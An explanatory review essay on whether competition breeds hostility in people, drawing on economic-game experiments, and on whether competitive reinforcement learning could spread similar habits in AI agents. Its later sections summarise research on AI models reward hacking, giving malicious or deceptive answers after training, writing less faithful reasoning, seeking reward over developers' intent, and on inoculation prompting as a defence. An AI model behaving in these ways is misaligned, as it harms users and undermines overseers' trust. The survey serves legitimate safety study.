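Signs of hostility are clearest in games where rough behaviour can help a child win, and the contrast between football and tennis players among American schoolboys fits this pattern. The comparison between games is indirect, because the children in these studies also differed in age, supervision and how long they played. A direct test would use one game and vary separately whether children compete and whether rough behaviour helps them. In musical chairs, for example, some classes could play until one child is left while others keep everyone in, and in half the classes of each type the teacher could send out anyone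 who pushes. If only the classes where pushing works became more aggressive in the playground afterwards, the cause would be the reward for pushing and not the competition.

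## Habits learned from incentives and used on strangers

A child who wins musical chairs by pushing may conclude that pushing works and try it again in the queue for the slide, where there is no prize. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar process in adults, mostly with games played for money. They propose that people adopt whatever usually works in daily life as a default, then apply it without much thought in situations where it no longer works.

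The best-known version is the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). Someone who always tips at restaurants near home, where the staff will remember him, also tips in a town he will never visit again. If he stopped to think, he would realise he gains nothing by it, but thinking takes effort and the habit usually serves him well. Selfish habits could carry over in the same way. An employee whose colleagues all compete for one bonus may learn to keep useful information to herself, and then do the same with her neighbours.

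Under the General Aggression Model, people carry over what they have rehearsed, whereas if habits come from incentives, they carry over what has been rewarded. The difference matters for a footballer whose fouls nearly always give the other team a penalty, because he has practiced fouling often but has also learned that it is a bad idea.

### Why the chance of meeting again matters

Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The points below come from *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016).

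| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 4, the other gets 4 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

In a single round, you earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. If he cooperates, you get 5 points instead of 4, and if he defects, you get 1 instead of 0. He is in the same position, so two players who each look after themselves get 1 point each when they could have had 4. The game is not zero-sum, because the players' combined earnings can be 2, 5 or 8 points.

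Defecting is less attractive if the players are likely to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner. A pair then plays 1 / (1 − 7/8) = 8 rounds on average. Suppose also that your partner cooperates until you defect, and never cooperates again after that. Your expected totals are:

always cooperate: 4 × 8 = 32

always defect: 5 + 1 × 7 = 12

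If the chance of another round is only 1/8, a pair plays 1.14 rounds on average. In this version, Peysakhovich and Rand also raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 6:

always cooperate: 4 × 1.14 = 4.6

always defect: 6 + 1 × 0.14 = 6.1

In the long games, cooperating is worth a try even with a partner you know nothing about. Suppose that some partners play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and that the rest always defect. If you play tit for tat, you earn an average of 32 points with a partner who does the same and 7 with a defector. If you always defect, you earn 12 with a tit-for-tat partner and 8 with a defector. Trying to cooperate therefore gains you 20 points with the first kind of partner and loses you 1 with the second, so it is worthwhile if more than one partner in 21 plays tit for tat.

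### Twenty minutes of practice

Peysakhovich and Rand ran six sessions with 96 people at a Harvard laboratory. They randomly assigned each session to play either long games or short ones. In less than 20 minutes, people in the long games played 53 rounds with 10 partners, and people in the short games played 51 rounds with 45 partners. Most people learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

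Everyone then played several other games once each, with anonymous partners whose earlier choices they did not know. In the dictator game, one person receives 100 points and decides how many to give to someone who has no say. In the trust game, one player can give money to another, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return.

| Share of the money given | After long games | After short games |
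|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Money returned in the trust game | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Dictator game online, with outsiders as recipients | 27.4% | 16.5% |

Differences in wealth can't explain these results, because the researchers gave players of the short games a larger starting sum to make up for their lower earnings. The last row comes from another experiment, with 237 Americans, in which the recipients had not played any of the earlier games, so the givers could not have been rewarding or punishing former partners. Players of the short games were also less inclined to agree that most people can be trusted.

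If these are habits, people who stop to think should show less carry-over. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf of bread after 12 days. The tempting answer to when it covered half the loaf is 6 days, but the right answer is 11. The carry-over was clear among the 65 people who missed at least one puzzle, but not statistically significant among the 31 who solved all three. It was significantly weaker in people who solved more puzzles (p = 0.028). But the puzzles also require some skill with numbers, so the people who solved them may have been quicker to understand the new games.

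The laboratory results are less certain than their small p-values make them look. People in the same session learned from one another, so each kind of session provided only three independent cases. Even if the training had no effect, there would be a one-in-ten chance that all three sessions of one kind came out more generous than all three of the other. The online experiment makes a fluke much less likely.

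The experiment also had no untrained group, so the short games may have made people stingier, or the long games may have made them more generous than usual. Only the first would be a harmful effect. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans to resemble the players of the long games, because people in a country with strong institutions usually benefit from cooperating. If they are right, the short games caused most of the effect.

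The habit may not last long once it is no longer rewarded. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two studies, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which players moved from repeated games that rewarded cooperation to games that did not. Cooperation dropped sharply at once, though it stayed slightly above its eventual level for the first few decisions. But people outside the laboratory often live under the same incentives for years, which would keep renewing the habit. Peysakhovich and Rand also cite Herz and Taubinsky, who found that trading in highly competitive markets greatly and persistently reduced people's concern for fairness in later bargaining.

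### What people carry over

If people carry over whatever behaviour has been rewarded, games that reward generosity should make them more generous elsewhere, but no more willing to punish selfish people, since punishing earned them nothing. If people instead learn what counts as proper behaviour, the games should increase both generosity and willingness to punish. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested this online with 516 Americans in *From good institutions to good norms* (2017). Groups of three played ten rounds in which each person could contribute to a shared fund, which grew and was then split equally. Most groups faced random inspections, with a fine for anyone found to have contributed less than the maximum. Contributions averaged 46 percent without inspections and 83 percent with them.

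The participants then made decisions involving new people. In a dictator game, those who had earlier played without inspections gave away 25.3 percent of their money and those who had played with them gave 32.4 percent, a difference of about 0.27 SD. When they could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had taken money from a third person, the first group spent 25.6 percent and the second 28.4 percent, a difference that was not significant.

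This favours the idea that people carry over behaviour that has been rewarded. But in a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand found that players of the long games spent more on punishing selfish strangers. In a larger study, Stagnaro and colleagues found more punishment only among people who had just played the dictator game. They suggest that being generous made these people less tolerant of selfishness in others.

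Contributing was also probably not the most profitable choice in Stagnaro and colleagues' groups, even with inspections. A player who kept a point instead of contributing it gained 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the version. The most frequent inspections caught people one time in five, so the expected fine was 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. Contributors therefore earned less on average than if they had kept their points, though they may not have realised it. So people may carry over what they and those around them have been doing, whether or not it was the most profitable choice.

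Habits can also spread between activities that go on at the same time. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical games, each with a shared fund, but enforced cooperation in only one. Cooperation generally increased in the other game too. In a 2017 version, they put this increase at up to 30 to 40 percent of the effect in the enforced game.

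People can become less generous without a rival or a reward for selfishness. *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which participants came to a laboratory twice, and each time decided how much of a windfall to share with anonymous strangers and how much of their earnings to donate to charity. They shared and donated less on the second visit. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe attributes the decline to the first visit, when nobody thanked participants for being generous or criticised them for being stingy. He leaves open whether they had formed a new habit or had thought the decision through. If an experiment measured generosity before and after a competition without a comparison group, researchers could easily mistake this decline for an effect of competing.

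*Rethinking spontaneous giving* objects to the whole account on the grounds that people must notice that two settings are alike before they can apply a habit from one in the other, and this may take some thought. The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game are easy to see as alike, since both are played for points at a computer a few minutes apart. A rugby match and a family dinner have much less in common, which may be one reason athletes can bracket their morality. Researchers also disagree about whether people's first impulse is to cooperate. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* notes that some repetitions of the original experiments did not find such an impulse.

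### Forty-five experiments on competition

Players in the prisoner's dilemma don't have to beat each other, so these experiments show the effect of rewarding selfishness, not of competition itself. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested competition directly in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design online experiments comparing people who competed with people who did not, and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants in total. The teams registered their plans in advance and the analysis included every result, so there was no publication bias.

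People who competed behaved slightly less morally, by 0.086 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52.4 percent of the time.

Results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve moral behaviour in about 30 percent of designs, even with an unlimited number of participants. The effect was significantly negative (p < 0.05) in seven of the 45 experiments and significantly positive in two. A single experiment on this question, however well run, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

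In 26 of the designs, the immoral act could help a participant win. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and anyone who reported more than a rival received a bonus. Such cheating shows how people behave during a contest, not what they carry over from it.

Only the other 19 designs can show carry-over, because in them the behaviour could not affect the result. In one, participants worked on a task with sliders, and the best of 25 won £10. Each participant then decided how much of 50 pence to donate to charity.

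Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between designs where immoral behaviour could help someone win and those where it could not. But the designs varied so much that this comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.17 SD, twice the average effect. So competition may have made people behave just as badly afterwards as during the contest, or had no effect afterwards.

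Two other results suggest that the average effect may be even smaller. When Huber and colleagues excluded four designs in which dropout rates differed between the competitors and the comparison group, the average for the other 41 was 0.066 SD. They also found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly, though a small effect is harder to detect with only half the designs.

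Most of the designs did not measure aggression either. Twenty-three measured cheating or deception, and 18 measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. The participants competed online against strangers for small prizes, so the results may not apply to a workplace where colleagues compete for promotion over several years.

### Competitive and cooperative jobs

In *Ode to the sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) compared two neighbouring fishing communities in Brazil. Fishermen in one had spent years working in groups, as sea fishing there requires, while those in the other fished alone on a lake. In experiments, the sea fishermen trusted and cooperated more and coordinated better as a group.

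However, the lake fishermen are not necessarily competing, so this comparison is evidence about cooperation rather than competition, as is the trial of cooperative learning in American schools. The communities may also differ in ways unrelated to fishing.

A comparison of bicycle messengers is closer to a test of competition. Carpenter and Seki, in *Competitive Work Environments*, cite a study in which messengers who earned a commission were 12 percent more likely to behave selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma than messengers who earned an hourly wage or shared their revenue. After the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who choose each job, the figure was still 11 percent. This suggests that selection explains little of the difference, although the researchers could adjust only for what they measured. Commission also rewards individual effort, and one messenger's delivery doesn't always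 cost another money.

If jobs change people, those who have done a job for longer should have changed more. *Where do social preferences come from?* (2015) reports this pattern among fishermen who regularly divide their catch within a team. Teams differed in how they shared, and the men's choices in a laboratory game matched their team's custom. The match was closer for men who had lived with the custom for longer, which makes it less likely that men had joined teams that already suited them. But men who disliked their team's custom may have left early, which could produce the same pattern.

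### Paying to destroy someone's money

Someone who gives a stranger 10 points instead of 20 is less generous, but the stranger is still better off than before. To measure a wish to harm, researchers need a task in which people can make someone else worse off and gain nothing themselves.

One such task is the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous participants each receive some money and decide whether to destroy part of the other's. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the experiments and cites a meta-analysis in which people chose to destroy about 30 percent of the time. They do so much more often when they can hide it. When Abbink and Sadrieh introduced the game in 2009, people destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions if the victim would know who had done it, and in nearly 40 percent if the loss could also have been an accident.

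Many people destroy others' money out of fear. In an experiment by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. When both players had this power, 77.8 percent of them faced or carried out such an attack, on one reading of the review's destruction rate. When only one player had it, nobody used it. But in some other experiments, between 11 and 16 percent of people destroyed money even though their victim could not harm them. People do this without having competed, so an experiment has to show that competition raises the rate.

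Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge (2016), in *Competition-induced punishment of winners and losers*, had pairs of people compete to do sums quickly, then let them destroy part of their opponent's money or, in other cases, another contestant's. Winners, especially those who had won by a wide margin, destroyed more of losers' money than other losers did. Winners lost about as much to other winners as to losers. This doesn't fit the idea that people turn aggressive mainly because losing frustrates them, although the most frustrated losers also punished other losers.

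A second study, *Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments* (Jauernig and Uhl, 2019), found that people destroyed a substantial amount of money when they saw the situation as competitive. To separate spite from fear, Jauernig and Uhl let contestants visibly give up the power to destroy. Some people still destroyed the money of an opponent who could no longer hurt them, which looks like spite. The other main motive was fear of being attacked first.

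These experiments are the closest in this field to a test of aggression after a contest, and they suggest that competing can make people want to harm one another. They don't support the idea that people were repeating a habit that had been rewarded, because destroying money could not help anyone do sums faster. The victims had also competed, and the destruction took place soon after the contest, so the results don't show how contestants would treat outsiders or how they would behave later.

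One design that Huber and colleagues tested also let players harm each other. After being ranked by performance, players could pay one unit to add up to 30 units to another player's money or remove up to 30. But the researchers scored the average change, so a lower score could mean that players gave less, destroyed more, or both.

The training experiments provide only weak evidence of harm. In their second experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand let people pay to reduce the earnings of others who had contributed to a shared fund. Players of the long games almost never did this to someone who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some players of the short games did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Players of the long games also took more money from selfish people, so learning to cooperate made them harsher towards some strangers.

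Unfair treatment can also lead people to harm someone who is not to blame. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Grosch and Rau in which some participants worked for nothing because the payment rule discriminated against them and ignored their performance. These participants destroyed more of their paid co-workers' money than did people who went unpaid under a fairer rule, although the co-workers had not chosen the rule. A contest with a biased referee could have a similar effect, whether or not competing is harmful in itself.

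The best evidence on long exposure comes from herders in southern Namibia, whom Prediger and colleagues studied in 2014. The herders lived in areas with similar cultures and politics, but those in some areas faced more competition for land because it produced much less. Jeon and Mago report that 40 percent of herders from the poorer land paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23 percent from the better land. Fear explains part of this, since most people who expected an attack destroyed money themselves. But even among those who did not expect one, 22 percent of herders from the poorer land destroyed money, compared with 7 percent from the better land.

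These herders had lived with scarcity for years, so a passing mood can't explain the difference. Competition may not explain it either, because people on poor land also have less money and more worries. If the anonymous partner came from the same area, he may have been a rival for the same grass, and a herder who destroyed the partner's money may not have wanted to hurt anyone else.

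## How far the human evidence applies to trained AI agents

Developers of AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in a game or a negotiation, can test directly whether competition makes an agent more aggressive elsewhere. They decide what an agent competes for, against whom and for how long, and they can train an identical copy without the competition. Researchers can't run the equivalent experiment on people, such as randomly assigning families to poor grazing land and seeing how they treat strangers ten years later. Where developers haven't run the test, the human findings can serve as a substitute, but how well depends on whether competition changes an agent in the way it changes a person.

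### How competitive training works

An agent's parameters are the numbers that determine how likely it is to choose each possible action. In competitive training, the agent plays a round and a program records who won. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the choices the agent made become slightly more likely if it won and slightly less likely if it lost. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. It is a kind of reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning from scores instead of from examples to copy.

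AI agents in competitive training often play against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes self-play for language models in text-based, two-player zero-sum games. The games stay difficult because the opponent improves along with the agent, whereas models that trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses. *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up this kind of training with artificially generated games.

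Reinforcement learning doesn't need an opponent. A model might answer the same maths problem eight times, after which the algorithm reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. These answers compete in a sense, but none can make another fail. In a contest with an opponent, an agent can gain by making someone else do worse, which could teach it to harm others.

A win also reinforces whatever else the agent did in that round, including things that didn't help. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out how fast such a habit spreads. For a trait that an observer can see in the response itself, such as a threat:

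change in the average level of the trait = covariance of w and s

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and w is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when responses with higher s tend to have higher w. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads from one generation to the next.

Suppose an agent makes threats in 20 percent of its negotiations, mostly in those where it also argues well. An update makes each response with a threat 1.2 times as likely and every other response 0.95 times as likely. The share of responses with threats rises four points, to 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24. This rise equals the covariance between making a threat and the multiplier a response receives, which is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. The rise is the same whether the threats won the negotiations or only accompanied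 the arguments that did.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a simulation where the trait had no effect on reward. The trait spread when it tended to accompany better actions and declined when it tended to accompany worse ones. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on giving the correct answer. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

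With four options, a hint that is right half the time is better than a guess. Following hints was therefore a useful shortcut, more like pushing in musical chairs than a habit that happened to go with winning. The models had no opponent, and the researchers trained only three at each level of hint accuracy.

The equation isn't enough to predict whether a habit will carry over from one kind of prompt to another, because it applies only to the kind on which researchers measure the trait. To know whether the negotiating agent will also threaten someone who asks for a recipe, they would have to know how much practice in negotiation changes its responses to such requests. That depends on how the model generalises, which the human evidence might help to clarify.

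### Why people might be a guide

The argument for using human evidence is strongest for language models, because they learn from human text to imitate many kinds of people before anyone trains them to win. On one view, reinforcement learning (RL) then mostly makes the model more like some of these characters and less like others. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues against this view. If the view is right, rewarding ruthless play makes the model more like the ruthless characters it has read about, who may also be unpleasant outside the game.

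An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fits this view. The researchers trained a model to express odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave more malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Nobody had rewarded or demonstrated malice, so the model can't simply have repeated a practised habit. Tan and colleagues suggest that it inferred some ill intent from the examples and moved away from its usual helpful character.

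A model that imitates characters learns which traits go together in text, whatever the reason. If writers describe wrestlers as quick to fight, training a model to act like a wrestler could make it more aggressive, even if wrestling doesn't make people aggressive and quick-tempered boys simply choose it. The selection effect that misleads researchers studying athletes could therefore cause aggression to carry over from a model's training to other situations.

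Another argument for applying the human evidence to AI agents is that both people and agents can learn habits from reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions, can be activated by particular contexts, and gain or lose influence in training. These patterns resemble the scripts in the General Aggression Model. An agent might learn a pattern such as "when the other side is weak, press harder". Its effect outside the game would depend on whether the pattern is activated only in games or in any conversation with a weaker party. In Peysakhovich and Rand's experiments, people who had been rewarded for selfishness for 20 minutes were also selfish toward strangers, so a habit learned from reward can spread at least between similar games.

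*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* objects that RL does more than choose among characters. Under enough training pressure, the reasoning a model writes before answering can become harder for people to read and a less faithful account of how it reached the answer. That would be surprising if RL only made the model more like one human character than another. RL favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any person behaves that way, although light training may still look like a choice of character.

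If this is right, evidence about people should apply best to a language model with a little competitive training, and less well as that training becomes more intense. It should apply least to an agent that learned a game from scratch, without training on human text. Such an agent may also have no way to be hostile outside the game, for example if it can only place stones on a board.

### Differences between people and agents

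Much of the evidence on people comes from the minutes after a contest, when a racing pulse or anger over a defeat may affect their behavior. Agents don't have the physical reaction, and a language model usually starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, so these passing effects give no reason to expect hostility in a model's later conversations. The evidence on habits is more relevant, because training changes parameters that the model continues to use afterwards.

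Two differences suggest that competitive habits carry over more in AI agents than in people. First, the preschoolers in the study by Bay-Hinitz and colleagues played competitive games for half an hour a day and spent most of the rest of their time in situations where pushing others didn't help them, while an agent may train only on competition. Second, people in economic games quickly drop a habit that no longer benefits them, but an agent usually can't, because its parameters stay fixed once people start using it. The gap between agents and people is smaller for a language model that also trains on coding, medicine and ordinary requests, where treating the user as a rival would not be rewarded.

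**Morals and social ties.** People have usually learned not to hit others long before they join a wrestling team, and their families and friends keep reminding them. An agent trained from scratch has no such restraint, which again suggests that more aggression would carry over from competition. Language models, however, start with some social tendencies. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated more than human participants in all three games tested. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players took turns, it often cooperated even after the other player had defected. Payoff size had little effect on its choices.

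The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and forgave occasional defections, while GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single defection. Developers therefore can't assume that all models will be equally restrained when competitive training begins.

This starting point matters because RL can reinforce only what an agent already does at least occasionally. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if no response showed it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses simple models to study how a model's tendencies before RL shape the result, including a rich-get-richer effect in which a behaviour that is common at the start has more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common still. A model that often makes threats may therefore soon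 rely on them, while one that almost never does may find another way to win first.

Training can also weaken an agent's existing restraint if that restraint makes it win less often. However, an agent has no friends to impress, so the cause Kreager proposed for football players' fights would be absent from most training, unless the reward came from observers who liked aggression.

Athletes can tell a game from ordinary life because it has a whistle, a pitch and an opponent who agreed to play. An agent that has only ever competed has no ordinary life to contrast with the game, so we should expect its habits to spread more widely. A language model is in between. It can recognize from a task's description that the task is a game, but whether that keeps the game's habits separate depends on how it was trained to use that information.

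AI agents don't choose whether to train competitively. If contact sports are linked to fighting partly because more aggressive people choose to play them, then the link overstates how much competing will change an agent. This leaves aside any effect of imitating aggressive characters. Developers can also avoid this selection problem by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing them.

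Human contests mostly reward winning, and officials punish deliberate injury. Developers can reward an agent for anything, including damaging a rival, and the agent faces no penalty for harm unless someone programs one. Reassuring results from board games or the Good Behavior Game therefore don't apply to an agent that learns to win by doing harm, because rough behaviour doesn't help anyone win those games.

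These differences mostly suggest that an agent trained only to beat others could change more than people do, but they don't show how much more. We can't estimate that by multiplying the average carry-over in people by an agent's hours of practice, because the agent may also be learning something quite different from what a person would learn.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If athletes can bracket their morality, a model might do something similar when told that different rules apply. Two teams tested a version of this idea in 2025, and both called their method inoculation prompting. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction asking for that behaviour, then tested the models without the instruction.

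Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then answered other questions the same way. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Apparently, because the instruction already explained the Spanish, the model didn't learn to use Spanish in general.

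The researchers then trained models on data known to cause wider misbehavior. One set of examples contained insecure computer code, and another contained reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, such as writing a program that passes the test without solving the problem. Models trained on either set also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models gave far fewer such answers when later tested without that instruction. The same instruction worked for the odd tastes in art and music.

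Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings. In the setting nearest to aggression, they trained a model on about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and abusive, taken from an online forum where people try to change each other's minds. With four of the five training instructions, including one that asked for a very mean and disrespectful reply, the model later wrote less abusive and slightly more persuasive replies than a model trained without an instruction and given a safety instruction only at the test.

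The instruction has to describe the behaviour accurately. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, an instruction that mentioned only writing code did not prevent the wider malice, but one that mentioned subtle errors in the code did. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked poorly. They also found that small changes in wording could matter a great deal. When they trained a model to agree with users, telling it to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct helped much more than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

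Inoculation resembles bracketed morality. In both cases, the rules of the game or the instruction explain conduct that would normally suggest a bad character, and the conduct spreads less to other settings. Both separations can also fail when the boundary is unclear. Tan and colleagues found that the test-time instruction "You write insecure code" could bring out broad malice in the inoculated models, although it contained no request for malice and had never appeared in their training. Football players whose friends cheer violence on and off the field may have a similar problem.

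But the comparison is limited, because an athlete can judge that a hard tackle is acceptable since the opponent agreed to play, while the model may be making no moral judgement at all. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less. The same method also works for speaking Spanish, which has no moral content.

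The separation also covers different behaviour in athletes and in models. An athlete who brackets successfully stops tackling people when the match ends. Tan and colleagues' models that had learned to write insecure code still wrote it without the instruction, but the instruction had kept the habit from spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour. A comparable athlete would keep fouling in friendly games but treat people well outside sport. The instructions also asked for bad behaviour outright, whereas the rules of a sport permit rough play within limits.

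Most importantly for competition, neither experiment had an opponent, and both used fixed examples for the model to copy. In a contest, the agent produces its own behaviour, so an instruction to be ruthless might lead it to try more ruthless moves, some of which would win and become more common. To avoid this in later work with RL, Wichers and colleagues propose having the model respond to the ordinary instruction and adding the request for bad behaviour only when researchers use the response to adjust the model's parameters. Even if this works for abusive forum posts, it may not keep a habit of harming rivals inside the game.

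### Models trained with a rival

El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two language models, each with about eight billion parameters, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and each of 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose the one they preferred. One method trained the model to reproduce the message most readers chose and the reasoning that led to it. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

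El and Zou used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained it before and after training by the second method.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
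| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The other training method raised the same nine. The trained models also did better with the simulated readers, winning up to 57.5 percent of comparisons with their untrained versions. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

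Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. El and Zou emphasise that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 percent, but the rise was from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. If each rate comes from one message per test item, posts with disinformation rose from 17 to 49, far more than chance would explain. Sales pitches with misrepresentation rose only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the check for harmful content three times, but this measures only how consistent the checking was, not whether repeating the training would have given the same result.

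Harmful content and success did not always rise together. Under the first training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but its win rate was only 0.08 percentage points above 50 percent. Llama became better at attracting readers on social media while its disinformation fell.

This experiment involved only a weak form of competition, because the rival was another draft by the same model, and the model could do nothing to hinder it. The training would have been much the same if the readers had scored each message separately and the researchers had kept the better ones. Without a comparison to training with separate scores, we can't tell whether the harmful content came from competing or from learning to please an audience.

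El and Zou also tested the models only on new items from the same tasks. Their tests resemble the designs of Huber and colleagues in which people could cheat to win, so they show how a model may behave in a contest but not what it carries over to other situations. Inventing a silicone watch case to make a sale is dishonest, but it isn't aggression unless the aim is to harm the buyer. The increase in populist rhetoric is closer to hostility. In one example, a general promise to defend the constitution became an attack on "the radical progressive left". But writing a harsher campaign statement for a candidate doesn't show that the model would treat anyone badly in another task.

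In SPIRAL, models that trained on zero-sum games against a real opponent became better at reasoning in other tasks, and this held for several families of models. So competition can change what a model does outside the game. But a model can reason better without becoming more hostile, so this result doesn't show whether hostility would carry over too.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacking model tried to provoke harmful answers from a defending model, and the defender became safer as the two trained against each other. The defender won by refusing to do harm, much as teams win the Good Behavior Game by behaving well. Training against an opponent is therefore not enough on its own to make a model more harmful.

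### Varied training without an opponent

Whether a habit spreads may also depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

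If an agent plays 1,000 rounds of one game, it can earn reward in every round with either a trick specific to that game or a general habit of working out what the scorer rewards. If it instead plays ten rounds of each of 100 games, the trick can earn reward in only ten rounds, while the habit can still earn it in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by thinking about what will earn reward. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even when it is rare at the start.

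Neither argument requires an opponent, but both have consequences for competition. In a zero-sum game, anything that hurts the opponent helps the agent. A habit of weakening the other side could therefore earn reward across a wide range of such games, and training on more of them might make the habit stronger and more general. If training also included games that players can win only by cooperating, the habit would often reduce the agent's reward, and the agent would do better to check first whether hurting the other player would help it. This is an inference from the theory, and an agent that checks first might still harm people whenever doing so increased its reward.

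The evidence for reward-seeking itself is mixed, and neither of the two tests described here involved an opponent. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of a model from different stages of RL that their grader would reward one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. More RL evidently doesn't have this effect in every model, but the Olmo result doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

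Training can also spread good behaviour beyond the tasks it covers. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of human correction. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on 51,200 responses (100 steps of 32 prompts, with 16 attempts at each prompt). The model improved in subject areas it had not trained on and on general tests of safe behaviour. It also became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character.

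The same training had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough to improve these models, and that newer models had less room to improve. This experiment also had no opponent, so it can't show how competing would affect the same traits. It shows that rewarding a behaviour in some situations can change how a model behaves in others, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the model.
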